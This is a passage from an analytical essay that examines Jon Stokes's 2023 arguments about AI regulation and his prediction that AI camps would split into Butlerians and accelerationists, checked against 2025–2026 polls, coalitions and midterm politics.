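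He is right about the overlap, but it doesn't make the demand incoherent. The signatories asked labs to stop only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. A lab can spend six months testing GPT-4 without training its successor, much as a virologist can sequence a virus without making it more dangerous. What the lab learns will help it build a better model once the pause ends, so there is reason to doubt that a short pause would slow development for long.

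The overlap could cause trouble for regulators in another way. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* imagines two researchers who want computing power for an interpretability experiment, which would study how a model works internally. They consider the experiment free of risk, but a government agency has just turned them down again. Big AI labs and arms manufacturers get approval, probably because officials regard them as national assets and drafted the rules with their requests in mind. The scene is fictional, and although the post invites comparison with institutional review boards, the committees that vet research on human subjects, its account of how an AI agency would behave is a guess. Still, the worry is more serious than Stokes's, because it would apply even to a perfectly coherent law.

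### Fast take-off and "sci-fi nonsense"

Stokes calls the fear of extinction "sci-fi nonsense", yet he takes a fast take-off surprisingly seriously, objecting to uneven caps because they might cause one. Perhaps he is only adopting his opponents' premise to show that their remedy would worsen the danger they fear. But in the postscript he speculates on his own account that with GPT-5 OpenAI might "possibly rocket all the way" into a regime much more like superhuman AGI.

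Stokes could consistently think that a superhuman AGI is possible and that the idea of it killing everyone is absurd, but he would need to explain why that idea is absurd. The reason he gives is that nobody has seen a machine that could kill everyone, but nobody has seen the superhuman AGI he takes seriously either. The postscript is also awkward for his argument about caps. If building at larger scale is what might produce a superhuman AGI, a limit on scale at least targets the right thing.

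The reader who thought the danger needed only to be "not obviously dismissible" was multiplying the harm of extinction by its probability. If extinction is as bad as a million Chernobyls, a one-in-a-million chance of it is as bad as one certain Chernobyl, and a one-in-a-hundred chance is as bad as ten thousand. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 738 machine-learning researchers in 2022, 48 per cent gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome. Like Stokes, they hadn't seen an AGI, and they may be wrong, but he can't dismiss an opinion that common in the field with a phrase about science fiction.

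But the same arithmetic magnifies every remote catastrophe, including any that regulation might cause. If a badly enforced cap raised the chance of extinction by one in a million, the expected harm would also equal that of Chernobyl. Another reader of the essay compared Yudkowsky's alarm to the panic that made people abandon nuclear power, a case where caution also did harm. The first reader's argument is therefore a good reason to take extinction seriously, but it doesn't show whether the letter's remedy would make it less likely.

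### The June essay

Lawmakers had already begun work on AI rules by the time Stokes returned to regulation. Mowshowitz, in *AI #12* (2023), reported that Altman had called for licences and that draft European rules would in effect ban open-source models and access to models through APIs, the interfaces that let one program use another. The drafters also claimed authority outside Europe.

In "How To Regulate AI, If You Must", Stokes expected people mostly to regret the coming rules, because AI was so new that the rules would be "fighting the last war". But he also saw an opportunity, rare in human history, for people building AI or writing about it to set the terms of an argument that would last for generations. This is the nearest that the opening reprinted by RealClearBooks comes to a proposal, and it concerns who should shape the rules more than what they should contain. Stokes would have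 liked to write about a new companion to hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, that would study how machines generate text. But the rule-making was already under way, and he was "by and large not a fan" of the people doing it.

In March he argued that the letter's demand made no sense, and by June he wanted people like himself to help decide what replaced it. These positions are reasonably consistent, because if nobody can define a model's power, legislators will have to choose a substitute measure and will need advice from people who know the models. Many of those people make their living from AI and would gain from a lenient measure.

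## The prediction that everyone would join one of two sides

Near the end of *AI Safety*, Stokes predicted that most of the camps would converge on a real-life version of the Butlerian Jihad. In Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, this was a crusade against every machine that does the work of a human mind, down to the pocket calculator. Stokes called the people who would then want to slow or stop AI Butlerians. Everyone else would be an effective accelerationist like him, and that side already seemed to him "outnumbered".

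He called these the only two "minima", a mathematical term for the low points of a curve. Whatever people had first believed about AI, he thought they would end up on one side or the other, as a ball rolls into one of two valleys. He added that anyone who disagreed was wrong and might as well pick a side. He was partly joking, but his prediction rules out any lasting third position, so it is stronger than the claim that most people will want AI to slow down. He set no date, so events can't strictly refute his prediction.

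### Why the camps were supposed to merge

Stokes thought the Intelligence Deniers were "already fully Butlerian". They wanted to crusade against AI, and had adopted what he regarded as a half-mystical idea of human uniqueness to justify it. He expected the Boomers and most of the safetyists to join them, some because they had metaphysical objections of their own and others only because they wanted the same result. Nobody would have to change their mind about what was wrong with AI, only put up with other people's reasons, as the language police and the x-riskers had done over the pause letter.

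Stokes expected the Intelligence Deniers to dwindle. Quarrels would drive their allies to join the language police, and calling AI a fraud would get harder as the models improved.

Coalitions like this are common in politics, but they hold together best when the goal is vague. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) quote a truck driver in rural Minnesota who can picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night. He and an x-risker could both say that AI is moving too quickly. But a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) wouldn't save his job, since a truck doesn't need superintelligence to drive itself. A law requiring a human driver in every cab would save his job but wouldn't reduce the risk of extinction. A moratorium on new data centres might please both of them for a while,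 along with people living next to a proposed site, but those neighbours would be equally satisfied if the company built in the next county.

### Too fast, according to most Americans

Accelerationists are outnumbered in the United States. The article quoting the truck driver reports an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports similar results from February, when 63 per cent answered "too quickly" and 2 per cent "too slowly".

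Democrats and Republicans hardly differ on the pace of AI. In YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026), 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. This fits Stokes's view that AI cuts across older political divisions.

The polls are less clear about what people want done. Wanting AI to be developed more slowly doesn't necessarily mean wanting to get rid of it, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that chatbot use had risen substantially since the summer of 2024, with about a quarter of adults using one every day. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until somebody proved it safe. At least a third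 of respondents must have supported both, although the first policy lets development continue and the second stops it. The institute campaigns for a halt, so its figures should be treated with care, but the overlap suggests that many people were expressing a general wish for caution more than choosing a policy.

Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. Fox News found that eight in ten wanted a careful approach to developing it, but 28 per cent would have the technology industry oversee it, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress. Those who chose the industry are unlikely to be Butlerians.

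The majority also doesn't share the x-riskers' main fear. Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*, about whether people worried about extinction should build a mass movement, cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. It also describes a protest march in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people opposed to the race to build more powerful AI.

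The following month somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. According to the same article, the man police arrested had reportedly posted as "Butlerian Jihadist" in an online forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. The name presumably came from *Dune*, and there is no sign that he had read Stokes.

### From Bernie to Bannon

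The behavior of politicians and activists supports Stokes's prediction better than the polls do. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The signatories listed in the institute's newsletter include Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

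The signatories also include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, who could sign without giving up their jobs because the statement would forbid only a kind of AI that nobody has yet built. The statement is therefore far from a crusade against thinking machines. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) notes that Silicon Valley ignored the institute's 2023 call for a pause. A statement that laboratory employees can sign in good conscience may also be easier for their employers to ignore.

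The National Conservatism conference in Washington, a month before the statement, was more openly hostile. Nearly all the speakers were suspicious of the technology industry. Geoffrey Miller, whom Stokes had seen back Gary Marcus on Twitter in March 2023, called for a literal holy war against AI developers as "betrayers of our species". He then berated the chief technology officer of Palantir, a software company that works for the military, saying that the industry was secular and globalist, wanted mass unemployment and planned "UBI-based communism" (UBI is universal basic income). Another speaker proposed an alliance with labour unions, an idea that had been almost taboo in that group.

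Stokes predicted this mixture, but Miller had belonged to the AI safety community for some time, so his speech isn't evidence that conservatives are adopting its views. Some of the other complaints could disappear without anyone slowing AI. For example, a person who dislikes chatbots because they sound liberal may be satisfied with a conservative one.

A year later the American right was still arguing about it. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) describes an event where the activist Joe Allen called data centres incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" that he said had already broken out and invaded other companies. Allen was expressing an x-risker's worry, the loss of control over AI, in the language of border policy, which would have been familiar to Stokes's red Boomers.

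The most important recruit on the left has been Senator Bernie Sanders. In February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky in Berkeley, and in April he hosted a panel on the "existential threat" of AI with Max Tegmark, who joked that a "Bernie to Bannon coalition" had appeared in the previous five months. Sanders kept his own reasons for joining the x-riskers, including his distrust of billionaires, but he also adopted theirs, telling the audience that humanity might lose control of AI with catastrophic consequences. Stokes's theory doesn't require this second step, since a blue Boomer like Sanders could have joined the x-riskers only for convenience.

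The midterm elections of November 2026 showed that the coalition's opponents could lose, and perhaps that the coalition could win. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, but that AI didn't seem to have decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills blamed on data centres. A legislator elected on those issues may vote for a strong AI law, but hasn't promised to stop anyone from training a larger model.

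### Allies who refuse the alliance

The Intelligence Deniers, who were supposed to be Butlerians already, have been the least willing to join. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls the computer scientist Scott Aaronson telling an audience in 2022 that the AI ethics and AI safety communities "despise each other". The hostility continued four years later, when Bender and Hanna (2026) spent most of a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, mocking the senator's panel clip by clip. Alex Hanna is a sociologist at the institute Timnit Gebru founded, and their guest, Nathalie Maréchal, works on technology policy at Northeastern University.

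Maréchal addressed Stokes's mechanism, which she called the "enemy of my enemy is my friend fallacy". Progressives dislike the big AI companies, she said, and effective altruists are also fighting the technology right, so people conclude that the two should be friends. She and Emily Bender thought neither side of the fight over existential risk represented most people's interests. But Maréchal admitted that far too many people in Washington were accepting the argument for an alliance, partly because effective altruists were spending heavily on congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. Her account is therefore evidence both for and against Stokes's prediction, since she rejected the alliance but it was attracting other people on the left.

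Maréchal complained that doomers always compare AI to nuclear weapons first, although nuclear weapons exist and nobody has seen a sentient superintelligence. Stokes had proposed a law about the same habit, but this unexpected agreement didn't make her an accelerationist. Her T-shirt read "Not Today Clanker" ("clanker" is an insulting word for robots), and she thought the industry's political project was to get rid of labour as a class.

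The group's technical scepticism has held up poorly, which bears on whether the group would dwindle. Hanna dismissed as "bullshit" the panel's claim that leading companies use AI to write almost all their code, but AI does now write most of it. She also discussed a set of programming problems on which the best score had risen from about 2 per cent in late 2023 to 93.9 per cent, and argued that such tests are a poor measure of real work. That is a reasonable criticism of a test, but it is less convincing as an explanation of everything the models can do.

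Yet the clique hasn't disappeared. Bender and Hanna have published a book, *The AI Con*, and this was the podcast's seventy-eighth episode. Their complaints about labour and concentrated power, which fit none of Stokes's camps, have spread well beyond them. Maréchal described a press conference where Bernie Sanders appeared with leaders of unions for nurses, teachers, flight attendants and car workers. Stokes expected progress in AI to isolate these critics, but unions have more reason to listen to at least half of what they say as the models get better at people's jobs.

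### Positions in neither valley

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed an alternative in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software, and to be warier of those that help an attacker or concentrate power. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he also considered giving the world the means to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. That would be much more drastic than what the 2023 pause letter proposed.

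Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both sides for a different reason. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates three things that people often confuse: new methods, the products built on them, and the adoption of those products by firms and institutions. Adoption is usually the slowest because organisations have to change how they work. Factories spent several decades doing this before they got the full benefit of electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to unfold slowly enough for people to keep control with fairly ordinary measures. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted parties, and would rather strengthen society's defences in many places so that no single failure is disastrous. Models have improved very fast since they wrote, and they may be wrong about adoption, but they still hold a third position.

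Anthropic trains some of the most capable models in the world and also asks for regulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) describes a bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought that was too weak. Heads of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, as Ortutay and Sanders report, while President Trump has resisted one for fear of helping China. His reason has little to do with effective accelerationism, so the side that wants speed is also a coalition with different motives.

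Stokes could answer by counting anyone who wants any restraint on AI as a Butlerian. But the label would then include Anthropic, which builds frontier AI, and would no longer mean much. If he kept it for people who want to stop AI altogether, it would be informative, but there would be too few of them to make up one of his two sides.

People disagree about both what they want and what AI will be able to do, which is one reason two sides aren't enough. In *The Three AI Pills*, Mowshowitz argues that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about its future capabilities, and he sorts people into roughly four positions according to how capable they think it will become. Bender and Yudkowsky are both hostile to the AI companies, but she thinks superintelligence will never happen and he thinks it will kill everyone. They might vote for the same bill but would probably disagree about what it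 should say.

### What Stokes wrote in 2025

Stokes returned to these questions in two essays. "Be Not Afraid: Gods, Monsters, and Generative AI", which he published with Julie Fredrickson in July 2025, grew out of a conference the month before where they had "handed out AI whitepills", internet slang for reasons to be hopeful. He describes the audience as farmers, academics, dissidents and "not a few Uncle Ted fans". Uncle Ted is Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with mail bombs in a campaign against industrial society. The audience was strongly Butlerian but had little else in common. Stokes, who in 2023 had told his readers to learn the two sides and pick one, was now trying to win over people on the side opposed to his own.

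"Why I Am Agnostic About AGI & ASI" followed in September. Stokes still said, as he always had, that nobody had seen an AGI. In 2023 he had gone from that premise to ridiculing the fear of extinction, but by 2025 he was agnostic about whether such machines were possible at all, and he didn't "tend to get worked up about it". Agnosticism follows better from the premise than ridicule did. It also leaves less reason to expect everyone to choose a side, since a person who doesn't know whether AGI is possible can reasonably put off deciding whether to stop it. Most of his other posts that year were about how language models reason and how to get useful work out of them, including one about problems with Anthropic's coding tool that he concluded were his own fault.
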